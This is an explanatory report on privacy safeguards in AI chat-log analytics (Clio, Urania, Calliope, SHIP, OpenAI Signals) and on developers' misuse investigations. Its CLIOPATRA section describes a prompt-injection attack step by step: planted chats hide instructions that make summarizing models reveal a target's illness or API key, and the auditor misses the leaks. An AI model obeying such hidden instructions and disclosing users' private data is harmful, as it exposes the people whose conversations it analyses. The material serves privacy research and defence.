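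For ATLAS, Google uses automatic filters to remove contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information before summarizing, as Iscenko and colleagues describe. Google also replaces the identifiers in its logs with random ones, so that nobody can link a record to the rest of a user's activity. Clio has no separate filter of this kind and relies on the summarizing model to leave such details out.

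### The test on 5,000 conversations

Anthropic tested the layers in 2024 by having the auditor rate a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations at three stages (one table in the same paper gives 25,000). The auditor gave about 10% of the raw conversations a 1 or 2. After the first summaries, the share fell to about 1.5%. Nearly all the final cluster descriptions got a 5, a few got a 4, and none scored lower.

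The 5,000 conversations yielded far fewer descriptions to rate, because the final stage produces one description per cluster. If the clusters averaged 50 conversations, there were only about 100 descriptions. Finding no leaks among 100 descriptions is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 3%, which would be about 200 leaks in a run with 6,700 clusters.

The result also depends on the auditor. Anthropic tested it on 1,237 cluster descriptions. Of these, 607 were genuine and contained no private details, while models and staff had edited the other 630 to include fictional private details, such as names, addresses and financial information. The auditor classified 98% correctly. This is good evidence that it detects a name or an address, but weaker evidence that it detects details that identify someone only in combination.

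Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards might fail together. If all the models classify a person's age as harmless, for example, it will pass through every layer and the auditor will count the result as a success. The sample also consisted of ordinary conversations, so the test could not measure how well Clio resists deliberate attempts to make it leak private information.

### What redaction leaves behind

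Summaries of conversations pose the greatest privacy risk when they quote them. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted recognizable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations, then clustered the conversations and had a program describe each cluster by quoting examples. Planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. None appeared after Mehta dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and redacted the remaining descriptions, but this cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

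Both results were almost inevitable. When 60% of conversations contain a planted string, three random quotations will include at least one 94% of the time. The redaction program searched for patterns that matched the planted strings. Real chats can also identify someone through a combination of ordinary details, which no such pattern would match. But the experiment does isolate the cause of the leak, which was copying users' words into the output.

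Even careful redaction leaves clues about the writer. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, to infer three facts about each person from the rest. The accuracies below follow from the study's results for each group:

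| Fact inferred | Model correct | Correct if it always gave the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket (of four) | 52% | 40% |

The first 5% of a person's history was typically enough to infer their country and gender. The country result probably overstates what could be inferred after proper redaction, because the filter was not designed to catch place names. The study describes using a separate tool to find them, but only to count disclosures. Many Brazilians also revealed their country by writing in Portuguese.

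The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to label people who asked technical questions as male, Western and young. It labelled about half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. An advertiser using such guesses would therefore expose some people and misjudge others.

Facts that don't identify a person on their own, such as that he is a young Brazilian man, can identify him when combined with enough others. The risk is mainly in datasets that keep one person's chats together, such as donated chat histories. Clio and ATLAS summarize each conversation separately, so a reader has much less information about any one person to combine.

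Zaman and Garimella also found personal information in 34.5% of the original messages, while Clio's auditor classified 10% of whole conversations as private. The figures probably differ mainly because the definitions do. The higher figure includes any mention of someone's work, education or habits, while the auditor flagged text that could identify a person or a small group.

### How large a group has to be

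Companies set very different minimums for the groups they report:

| Study | Minimum | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ATLAS | 10 users | Each cluster used in the analysis |
| Anthropic Economic Index, first edition | 15 conversations from 5 accounts | Each occupational task |
| CanaryBench | 25 conversations | Each cluster description |
| OpenAI's 2025 ChatGPT study | 100 users | Each published result |

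OpenAI's minimum of 100 is ten times Google's minimum for clusters, but Google uses its clusters as an intermediate step, and only a small team of researchers can see them. Google's published counts of tasks and occupations used higher minimums of 25 and 50 users, which are closer equivalents to OpenAI's minimum.

Google calls its rule "K-anonymization". The term usually means that each person must share the same recorded attributes with at least *k* − 1 others (see *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator). The summaries of the ten users in an ATLAS cluster are only similar, so one of the users may still stand out.

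Aggregate results can also reveal information about individuals even when the group is large. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) include two examples. In the first, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that the five in one team together earn €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. In the second example, everyone on a team answers an anonymous survey, and nobody rates the company culture above 3 out of 5. A manager who sees the results knows that every member is critical of the culture, however large the team is.

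Clio's output allows similar subtraction. If 70 conversations in a cluster of 100 show low frustration and 29 show medium, the remaining conversation, which Clio withheld, must show high frustration. Anthropic doesn't consider this harmful unless it reveals something about an identifiable person.

A threshold also works only if the accounts in a group belong to different people. Someone who controls 99 accounts needs only one real user to reach a minimum of 100, and anything distinctive in that group's results will then be about that user.

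### The CLIOPATRA attack

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) turned this weakness into an attack on a local copy of Clio. In its scenario, an attacker wants to find out which illness someone has discussed with Claude. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from social media or a friend, and has a list of 47 possible illnesses. They also know which models Clio uses and the minimum cluster size. They can open Claude accounts and read the published cluster descriptions, but have no access to Anthropic's computers or anyone else's chats.

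The attacker writes chats that resemble what the target probably asked and hides instructions in them. This is called prompt injection, and it works when a model obeys text that it was only supposed to analyze. The attack has to succeed at each stage:

1. The summarizing model passes on the hidden instructions instead of paraphrasing them.
2. The clustering step puts the planted chats in the same group as the target's chat.
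3. The model that describes the group follows the instructions and includes the target's illness.
4. The attacker recognizes the description by the details they already knew.

The attacker plants one chat fewer than the minimum group size, which is meant to hide individual chats. If the target's chat joins the group, Clio publishes the description, which confirms to the attacker that the chat is there. Otherwise, Clio discards the group.

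For the main experiment, Annamalai and colleagues generated 100 synthetic medical chats and attacked them one at a time, with each placed among 1,000 real chats from WildChat. They repeated this with four families of models. As a baseline, they had Claude guess the illness from only the age, gender, symptom and list. It was right 22% of the time.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Chats grouped with the planted ones | Illness found by text search or guess | Illness found by a model reading the descriptions | Targets for which the attacker was confident | Confident answers that were right |
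|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 52% | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure, that the attack works on up to 65% of chats with nearly perfect precision, is for Qwen and covers only cases in which the attacker was confident. The higher figures of 71% and 81%, also for Qwen, include cases in which the attacker found nothing and guessed. The Claude results are the most informative about Clio, because Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude. With Claude, the attacker could be sure of the illness for 17 of 100 targets. Guessing would have been right for about four of those 17.

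Clio's first layer had already failed for 49 of the 100 targets, because Claude included the illness in its summaries despite instructions to omit identifying information. Claude probably couldn't do much better, since a summary of a question about lung cancer is of little use without the words "lung cancer".

In a variation with 100 coding requests, the attack also extracted the user's API key, a secret code that gives software access to a service, in 56 cases. This might be harder in practice, because each test request told Claude to reproduce the key exactly.

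Hiding a target among more chats made the attack much less successful in a test where the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one. With Claude models, the attacker could confidently name the illness for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. All of those answers were correct. However, someone who knows five symptoms can often guess the illness without the attack, and this baseline was 53% for the last group.

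Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio's auditor on 163 cluster descriptions, across the four model families, from which the attack had confidently extracted an illness. The auditor flagged none of them, even when the researchers ran it on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave the top score of 5 to more than half. The reasons in its output were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age and gender were common demographic information.

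This is defensible on the auditor's own scale, because thousands of people could match an age, a gender and an illness. The description does harm only if a reader already knows whom it describes. An auditor who sees only the text cannot know that such a reader exists, so asking a more capable model the same question is unlikely to help. The attack was far less precise against Urania, the Google system that adds random noise.

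Human reviewers might notice that a cluster about one patient looks odd, so the researchers wrote the planted chats as ordinary writing requests about the illness. For Claude, this lowered the share of confident answers only slightly, from 26% to 25%.

### Three tests and a motivated intruder

Whether such a leak matters legally depends on what counts as anonymous. Anonymous data fall outside European data protection law, so a company can share them freely. The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on 7 July 2026, and the public could comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft sets three tests:

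- No Record Isolation: the data contain no combination of attributes that is unique to one person. "The beekeeper with the only honey stall in town" would fail.
- No Linkage: nobody can connect the data to another dataset about the same person, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* puts it in its summary. Marta's hive readings would fail if she had also posted them on a beekeeping forum under her name.
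- No Inference: nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an identifiable person.

Data that pass all three are anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis, and may still turn out to be anonymous.

The third test is whether a guess about a person depends on that person's data. Someone told that green is a popular colour might guess that Connor likes green, but that guess doesn't depend on any data about Connor. One way to check is to remove a person's record, repeat the analysis and see whether the same conclusion follows. If it does, the conclusion came from general knowledge. CLIOPATRA's leaks fail this check because, without the target's chat, the planted group stays below the minimum and Clio never publishes it.

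The EDPB also requires protection for everyone in a dataset, so a method that identifies a single person can be enough to make the whole dataset personal data. The exception is when the attacker cannot tell which of their answers is right. In the board's example, someone estimates the salaries of all a company's employees and gets one right, but doesn't know which one. This exception does not cover the 2% of targets in the largest CLIOPATRA test, because the attacker knew when the attack had worked.

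But the only means that count legally are those someone is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. The board expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper. The same data can also be anonymous for one organization and personal for another that holds more information.

In Britain, the ICO asks companies to imagine a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder might be a journalist, a stalker, an industrial spy or an estranged partner, and can use the internet, public records and AI chatbots, and question people who know the target. A correct guess does not count as identification unless the intruder has some certainty. Companies should also consider what the intruder already knows. An estranged partner would probably know the target's age, gender and several symptoms, which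 is all the personal knowledge that CLIOPATRA needs.

### The Imperial College audit and the dispute about it

Anthropic based its privacy threat model, published in August 2026, on both sets of guidance. It lists four harms: linking a person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about them, learning such a fact about a small group, and exposing an organization's private plans. An attacker can cause harm without narrowing the data down to one person. Narrowing it to 20 people who want to end a relationship is much more serious than narrowing it to 20 who like swimming, which might be acceptable.

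CLIOPATRA causes the second harm on the list. In the threat model, however, the attacker knows only what a member of the public could reasonably find out. The ICO's test is broader because it also covers what partners, relatives and colleagues know privately.

Privacy specialists at Imperial College London failed to identify any user from the pilot's results. They had the cluster descriptions, an earlier version of this threat model, two weeks, and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available if needed. They did connect one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not consider this a violation, since many unrelated people used the project, but it plans to substantially raise its minimum number of users per cluster and make descriptions less likely to repeat such wording.

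Anthropic considered separately whether an attacker could plant chats, and judged this "possible, but so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the ...". The attacker would not know what the researchers were asking or when Anthropic was collecting data, because it publishes the sampling window only after a study. The planted chats would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a tight cluster and get past automated and human review. When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio.

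Annamalai and colleagues replied that the audit had assumed too weak an attacker. An outside researcher who helped to design a study, or a friend of one, would know much of the information that Anthropic relies on keeping secret. To guard against malicious researchers, Anthropic reviews every study's design and tries it on WildChat first. These checks might expose a question written to extract private details, but they would not reveal chats that the researcher later planted in Claude. The paper also cites Anthropic's September 2026 threat report as evidence that malicious actors routinely send huge numbers of conversations.

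Sending more chats does not overcome random sampling, though. If a study samples one in every 1,000 conversations and the target discussed the illness in only one, there is a 99.9% chance that the sample omits it, however many chats the attacker sends. To get 49 planted chats into the sample, the attacker would have to send about 49,000. The number drawn would also vary by chance, so the attacker could no longer ensure that it was exactly one below the minimum. If too many were drawn, the description might be based on 50 summaries that did not include the target's. In the experiments, the target's chat was always in the data.

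The protection is weaker for people who return to the same subject. If someone discussed an illness in 100 separate chats, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one was in that sample. An attacker who didn't care whom they exposed could also try many targets at once, although Annamalai and colleagues have not tested this.

Anthropic's case against planted chats therefore rests mainly on sampling and secrecy. Its four layers add little, because the attack got through all of them on the local copy. Anthropic describes planted chats as a way to push a target into a small cluster, and does not discuss hidden instructions that make a model reveal what it has read. The Imperial audit is good evidence that an outsider cannot identify people just by studying the published descriptions, but it did not test planted chats, because the specialists received finished results and could not plant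 any.

A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Volunteers could discuss invented illnesses with Claude during a real study. A second team that knew the volunteers' ages and symptoms could plant chats and then search the published clusters.

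## Differential privacy and what it costs

The CLIOPATRA attack worked because one extra chat could turn an unpublished cluster into a published one. Differential privacy adds random noise to limit how much any one chat can change the results of an analysis. This limit holds no matter what an attacker already knows or how many chats they plant.

### The definition

Take two datasets, $x$ and $x'$, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. In the definition that *Urania* uses, an analysis $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

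$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta.$$

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one conversation can raise the probability of any result to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its original value, plus a small amount δ. Researchers call ε the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. They usually set δ very low, such as one in a million.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a colleague's chat about an illness is in a dataset. If δ is zero, the published results can raise that suspicion only so far:

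| ε | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest the 1% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |
| 25 | 72 billion | Practically 100% |

These are upper limits, and most real attacks would learn much less.

When a company runs several analyses on the same data, their privacy budgets add up, but processing a noisy result further uses no more of the budget. A language model that is given only noisy results therefore cannot reveal more than the budget allows, even if it follows hidden instructions.

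### Noise on a single count

The simplest private result is a count of the users in a cluster. One user changes the count by at most 1, so it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$. The probability density of noise $z$ is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2} e^{-\varepsilon |z|}.$$

Moving the true count by 1 changes the density of any published value by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is what the definition requires. The published count will fall within these ranges about 95% of the time:

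| True count | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 users | 7 to 13 | −20 to 40 |
| 10,000 users | 9,997 to 10,003 | 9,970 to 10,030 |

The noise is the same size for both clusters. It hardly affects the large one, but at ε = 0.1 it makes the small one's published count useless, and about 18% of the time that count is negative. Differential privacy therefore obscures rare uses of a model much more than common ones.

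This example protects users because each user counts once. Systems that analyze chats usually protect only single conversations, which is a weaker guarantee. If the budget per conversation is ε, a person with $k$ conversations is guaranteed only a budget of $k\varepsilon$. With 20 chats at ε = 1, the budget is 20, which allows that person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 485 million. A system could protect the whole person by using at most 20 of each user's chats and adding 20 times as much noise, but then many more small clusters would disappear. Urania and Calliope, the two Google systems described below, both protect single conversations, and their designers leave protecting whole users to future work.

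### How Urania describes a cluster

Urania summarizes and embeds conversations as Clio does, but it adds noise wherever information about a group could reach the published result:

1. A private version of k-means uses noise when it places the cluster centres. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.
2. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters that fall below a minimum.
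3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
4. A language model writes the cluster's name and description from those keywords alone.

Marta's honey stall could not appear in a description, even if the summarizing model ignored its instructions, because no such phrase would be on the list. But "beekeeping" might not be on the list either, so her cluster could end up with a name about agriculture in general.

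The list of keywords could itself reveal private information if it contained a word from only one conversation. Urania can take the list from public chats or build it from the private ones by keeping only words whose noisy counts pass a threshold. With five keywords per conversation, ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, the formula in *Urania* gives a threshold of 66. A word found in a single conversation would then make the list about once in five million attempts.

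### What Urania loses

To measure the cost, the researchers ran Urania and their simplified copy of Clio on the public LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations and compared the topics in the two sets of summaries. The total budgets below include 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list:

| Budgets for clustering and keywords | Total ε | Topics from the Clio copy that Urania also found | Comparisons in which a model preferred Urania's summary |
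|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% | Not given |
| 10 and 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 and 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 and 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 and 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Even Urania's strictest privacy setting, ε = 5, provides a weak guarantee. At that setting, the number of topic clusters was 92% lower than at the loosest, falling from about 3,700 to 300. *Urania* attributes the loss mainly to the private k-means step, which places many cluster centres far from any conversation when the privacy budget is small.

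The last column seems to contradict this, since a language model usually preferred Urania's summaries at every setting. But when a model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. The researchers suspect that models choose broad descriptions because they seem comprehensive. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The Clio copy put the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania wrongly put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

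The researchers also tested privacy by hiding one medical chat among 99 others and trying to detect it from the summaries. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, their detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the Clio copy. They ran each system only 200 times, so chance could easily explain the difference. The detector was too crude to be a serious threat to either system.

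### The attack at ε = 25 and 50

CLIOPATRA was a much harder test. Annamalai and colleagues ran it against a version of Urania set up to favour the attacker, with the list of possible illnesses as its keywords. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the models used. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Against the copy of Clio, every confident answer was right.

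The noise helped because the target's chat adds only one to the count for the true illness. Suppose Urania uses 10 of its budget of 25 on keyword counts and allows five keywords per chat. With 46 other illnesses on the list, noise alone would give five or six of them a count of at least 1. The attacker might then see the wrong illness and be unable to tell. If Urania used all 25 on the counts, noise would give fewer than one illness in a hundred such a count, and the true one would usually stand out.

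Yet ε = 25 guarantees almost nothing in the worst case. The definition allows a result that has a one in 72 billion chance of occurring without the target's chat to become certain when the chat is included. A different attack might therefore succeed where this one failed, for example by combining several results about the same person. Annamalai and colleagues used such large values of ε mainly to compare Urania with Clio's automatic auditor, and they warn that companies don't typically use them. The experiment is good evidence that noise disrupts this attack, but the mathematical guarantee is too weak to explain why the attack failed. A meaningful guarantee would need a far smaller ε, at which Urania loses most of its topics.

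### Calliope and SHIP

Two Google systems from October 2026 are designed to preserve more detail with the same privacy budget. Calliope builds topics from common keywords instead of embeddings, so it doesn't need private k-means. It uses only keywords whose noisy counts pass a threshold. With a smaller budget, fewer keywords pass and the topics become broader, but they still make sense.

Cohen and colleagues compared Calliope with Urania on six public datasets at ε = 0.1, 1 and 10, although Urania's total privacy budget was twice as large. Both systems formed clusters of similar quality, but Calliope described them much better, so a model could more often match a conversation to the right description. However, none of the datasets consisted of conversations with a modern chatbot, and Calliope cost more, at about $175 on the largest dataset compared with $40 for Urania. At very small privacy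 budgets, there may also be no keywords left to describe a cluster. The model then invents plausible topics from its general knowledge, which an analyst could mistake for topics people actually asked about.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions an analyst wants to answer. For medical chats, one question might be which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. A language model identifies the two relevant attributes, symptoms and tests, and builds a hierarchy of categories for each. Some categories come from the data, if enough conversations mention them to pass a noisy threshold. The model adds others from general knowledge to cover rarer cases.

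SHIP then classifies every conversation and measures how often combinations of categories occur, adding noise to the results. It uses these noisy measurements to generate a synthetic table with similar patterns, in which no row describes a real conversation. Analysts can query the table as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget.

On WildChat at ε = 1, a model given only SHIP's output answered 63% of factual questions correctly, compared with 45% for the best of the other private methods and 6% for Urania. The comparison favours SHIP, which receives the questions in advance, while Urania is designed for open-ended exploration. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that using three-level categories both in SHIP and in the reference answers may have helped SHIP.

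SHIP's score on WildChat was lower at ε = 10 (59%) than at ε = 1, so something other than noise probably limited it. SHIP also had trouble when Chen and colleagues asked how people moved between topics within a conversation, because it treated each full sequence of topics as a category. Most long sequences were too rare to pass the threshold, so the output made conversations look simpler than they were.

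### Noise and sampling in OpenAI Signals

OpenAI Signals, the monthly statistics on ChatGPT use, also comes with a formal guarantee. In the data dictionary for the first release, OpenAI gives the parameters as ε = 2 and δ = 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of messages that users in the sample sent during the period. The noise comes from a normal distribution, and its size depends on how much one message can change the published tables. A message can affect at most 21 tables, by at most 1.5 in each, so its maximum combined effect is

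$$\Delta = \sqrt{21 \times 1.5^2} \approx 6.9.$$

OpenAI then chooses the standard deviation σ of the noise to satisfy

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma} - \frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma} - \frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\right) \le \delta,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *N* is about 78 billion, roughly the number of ChatGPT messages a month in mid-2025, σ is about 22 messages. For a topic that accounts for 8,000 of the 100,000 sampled messages, random sampling alone produces a standard deviation of about 86.

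OpenAI reduces the noise further because it analyzes only a sample. A message that never enters the sample cannot affect the results, so a company that samples a share *s* of messages can use a larger budget on the sample itself:

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\left(1 + \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{s}\right).$$

If *s* is 100,000 out of 78 billion, ε′ is about 15 and σ falls to two or three messages. That much noise barely affects the accuracy of global figures, though it could matter for an uncommon topic in a small US state. Most of the protection comes from the tiny chance that OpenAI samples a given message.

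An earlier methodology page from OpenAI described the noise as hiding the presence of "any single individual", but the dictionary guarantees this only for a single message. The average user in mid-2025 sent about 110 messages a month, so a budget of 2 per message would become 220 for the user's whole month. But such a user would have only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of having any message in that month's sample. The formal guarantee also weakens if OpenAI recalculates the same months with fresh noise, because the budgets for each release add up. Chatterji and colleagues had reached version 3.0 by October.

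### Google's study of image requests

In November 2026, Google published a study that used Urania on real private data from requests to its Nano Banana image models. For the study, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 without looking at any images or prompts. They sorted the conversations into five categories and about 800 clusters, and had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted to change the lighting.

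Many cluster names were specific, such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores" and "Visualizing Complex Organic Chemistry Structures and Reactions". Nearly 80% of requests linked to social media trends involved people. The users making these trend-related requests were about twice as likely to start over with nearly the same prompt as to ask for a small change.

The study reports a total budget of at most 0.04 per conversation, far below any setting in the original tests of Urania. If Google had used all of it on one count, without taking advantage of sampling, the noise would have had a scale of 25. Yet the study publishes hundreds of figures, including some for countries with little more than 100 relevant conversations. Sampling probably explains much of this, since if Google had sampled 1% of conversations, for example, it could have used a budget of 1.6 on the sample.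 The study's privacy section gives neither the sampling rate nor the scale of the noise, so readers cannot tell how precise the figures are.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check the model's labels against the conversations, so they treat the percentages as a guide to which uses are more common rather than as exact values. A prompt such as "make this look like this" is also meaningless without the uploaded pictures.

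### Analysis inside secure hardware

Differential privacy protects people from those who see the results, but the company still holds the chats, and an employee with access could run a different analysis without noise. Secure hardware called a trusted execution environment can prevent this. It is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. It can also issue a signed record of which program it is running. A user's device can check that record and release the key to the encrypted data only if the program is approved.

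Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 Google system that combines secure hardware with differential privacy. A language model extracts information from private records inside a trusted execution environment, and only totals with added noise come out. The noise is still necessary because secure hardware would run a copy of Clio exactly as written, so the CLIOPATRA attack would work just as well against it.

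Users still have to trust the chip maker, and researchers have broken into such environments before. The benefit is also smaller for an ordinary chatbot, because the company usually keeps readable logs so that users can return to old chats. An employee with access to those logs could still read the chats, even if the analysis were sealed.

### Why a lone abuser stays hidden

Differential privacy makes no distinction between a patient and a poisoner. If the presence of one conversation hardly changes the output, a conversation about making a nerve agent hardly changes it either. The definition puts a number on the problem. Suppose a private monitoring system raises a false alarm with probability $p$ when no such conversation exists. When there is exactly one, the probability of an alarm is at most

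$$e^{\varepsilon} p + \delta.$$

With a false alarm rate of 1% and ε = 1, the system would catch at most 2.7% of lone cases. To catch 90%, it would need an ε of at least 4.5. If the safety team could tolerate only one false alarm in a million, catching 90% would require an ε of at least 13.7, which is too large to offer a meaningful guarantee. A better algorithm would not change these limits, because they follow from the definition of differential privacy. Detection would also show only that the conversation exists, so the company would still have to identify the user before banning them.

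A company could still use differentially private statistics to notice a widespread scam, because the added noise would not hide ten thousand chats about it. *Urania* mentions detecting policy violations as one possible use of such summaries, which is realistic for common violations.

Research and enforcement could use separate systems, which would remove the conflict between protecting privacy and catching abusers. Researchers would publish only differentially private statistics, while a few authorized employees would investigate individual accounts under strict access rules. Clio already has separate research and safety runs, although neither has a formal privacy guarantee. Investigators don't need published statistics to identify an abuser, so the loss of detail is a better reason to hesitate over differential privacy than the need to catch abusers, which doesn't justify publishing statistics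 without formal protection.

But the reply also has drawbacks. Users would have a mathematical guarantee about what the company publishes, but not about what its safety staff can read. New kinds of abuse usually start small, so the company would have to look for them through enforcement, where privacy is weakest. Outside researchers would have only the differentially private statistics, so they could study common uses in detail but could not check whether the company was missing rare and serious harm.

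## How developers find and report misuse

Safety staff at AI companies search the same logs as usage researchers, but they look for a few people who are trying to hide. The companies publish threat reports on some of the misuse they find, and these reports are among the main public sources of evidence on how criminals and governments abuse AI models.

### From a lead to a ban

An investigation may start when a classifier flags a conversation, when a tool such as Clio shows many accounts making the same unusual request, or when someone outside the company sends a tip. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes cases that began with outside tips and cases that began with internal detection. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenary group, tipped the company off about a Russian speaker who was using Claude to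 produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic's own detection systems led it to a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, which it linked to a technology company in Istanbul.

Staff then read the conversations, look for related accounts and search the internet for whatever the user was working on. In one case, about 70 supposedly independent news sites used the same hosting, which let Anthropic trace them to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency.

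After banning the accounts, the company adds what it learned to its detection systems. It may also pass domain names and other identifying details to other companies or the authorities. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, Meta disrupted part of a Russian campaign on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI. Published reports can also help. According to the October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), an Anthropic report allowed OpenAI to link a network it had banned in 2024 to one that Anthropic had exposed.

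Banning a user doesn't always stop the misuse. Anthropic banned a user who had used Claude to help build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform ran on local models, so the ban didn't affect it.

### Abuse that no single chat reveals

Some abuse becomes visible only when a company compares accounts. In one early case, Clio grouped together a large number of conversations from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff looked into the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them.

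Clio also flagged several accounts whose heavy traffic suggested their owners were reselling access to Claude. In a third case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play. Anthropic does not usually ban someone for a single chat of this kind, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. A search for exact phrases would have missed several of these networks.

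Similar requests don't prove misuse, though. Two hundred students with the same marketing assignment might also ask for keywords on one topic in the same week, so staff have to check whether the accounts have anything else in common before banning them.

### OpenAI's reports since 2024

OpenAI published its first threat report, on the use of its models by state-affiliated groups, in February 2024. That May, its report *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) concluded that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said at the time that AI could help propagandists write more and translate better, but not help them reach people, according to Michigan Public (2024).

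Later reports covered a wider range of abuse. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) has ten case studies, including ones on fake job applicants, hackers, a scam and the return of an influence group called STORM-2035. In another case, the operators had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how they had set up and run their operation. The activity OpenAI then saw on social media closely matched the review, according to WGBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

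Office paperwork of this kind has become one of OpenAI's best sources. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose staff used ChatGPT to write daily reports on each victim and how much more money they might extract. The reports suggested the scam was making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify the figures.

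In June 2026, OpenAI reported on two China-linked campaigns. One blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices, and the other dealt with tariffs and falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* found no evidence that the data centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in associating opposition to them with Beijing. But it acknowledged that the campaign exploited concerns people already had, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* called the underlying debate legitimate.

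In August, OpenAI traced some AI-generated social media posts to the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank whose "sovereignty index" favoured Russia. Investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked on its website were copied from work published elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). None of the website's articles came from OpenAI's models. The chats exposed an operation much larger than the part ChatGPT had helped with, as they did in the two cases below.

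### The Chinese "cyber special operations" user

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. She had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents and accusations that she had far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. If OpenAI had banned the account after the first request, it would not have seen the second.

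The user also had ChatGPT edit reports on a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, which the user called "cyber special operations". These reports mentioned more than 100 tactics, 300 operators in the user's province alone, and thousands of accounts across more than 300 foreign platforms. In one report, operators posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. The teams also experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

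All of this was only the user's account, so OpenAI's investigators looked for details distinctive enough to check:

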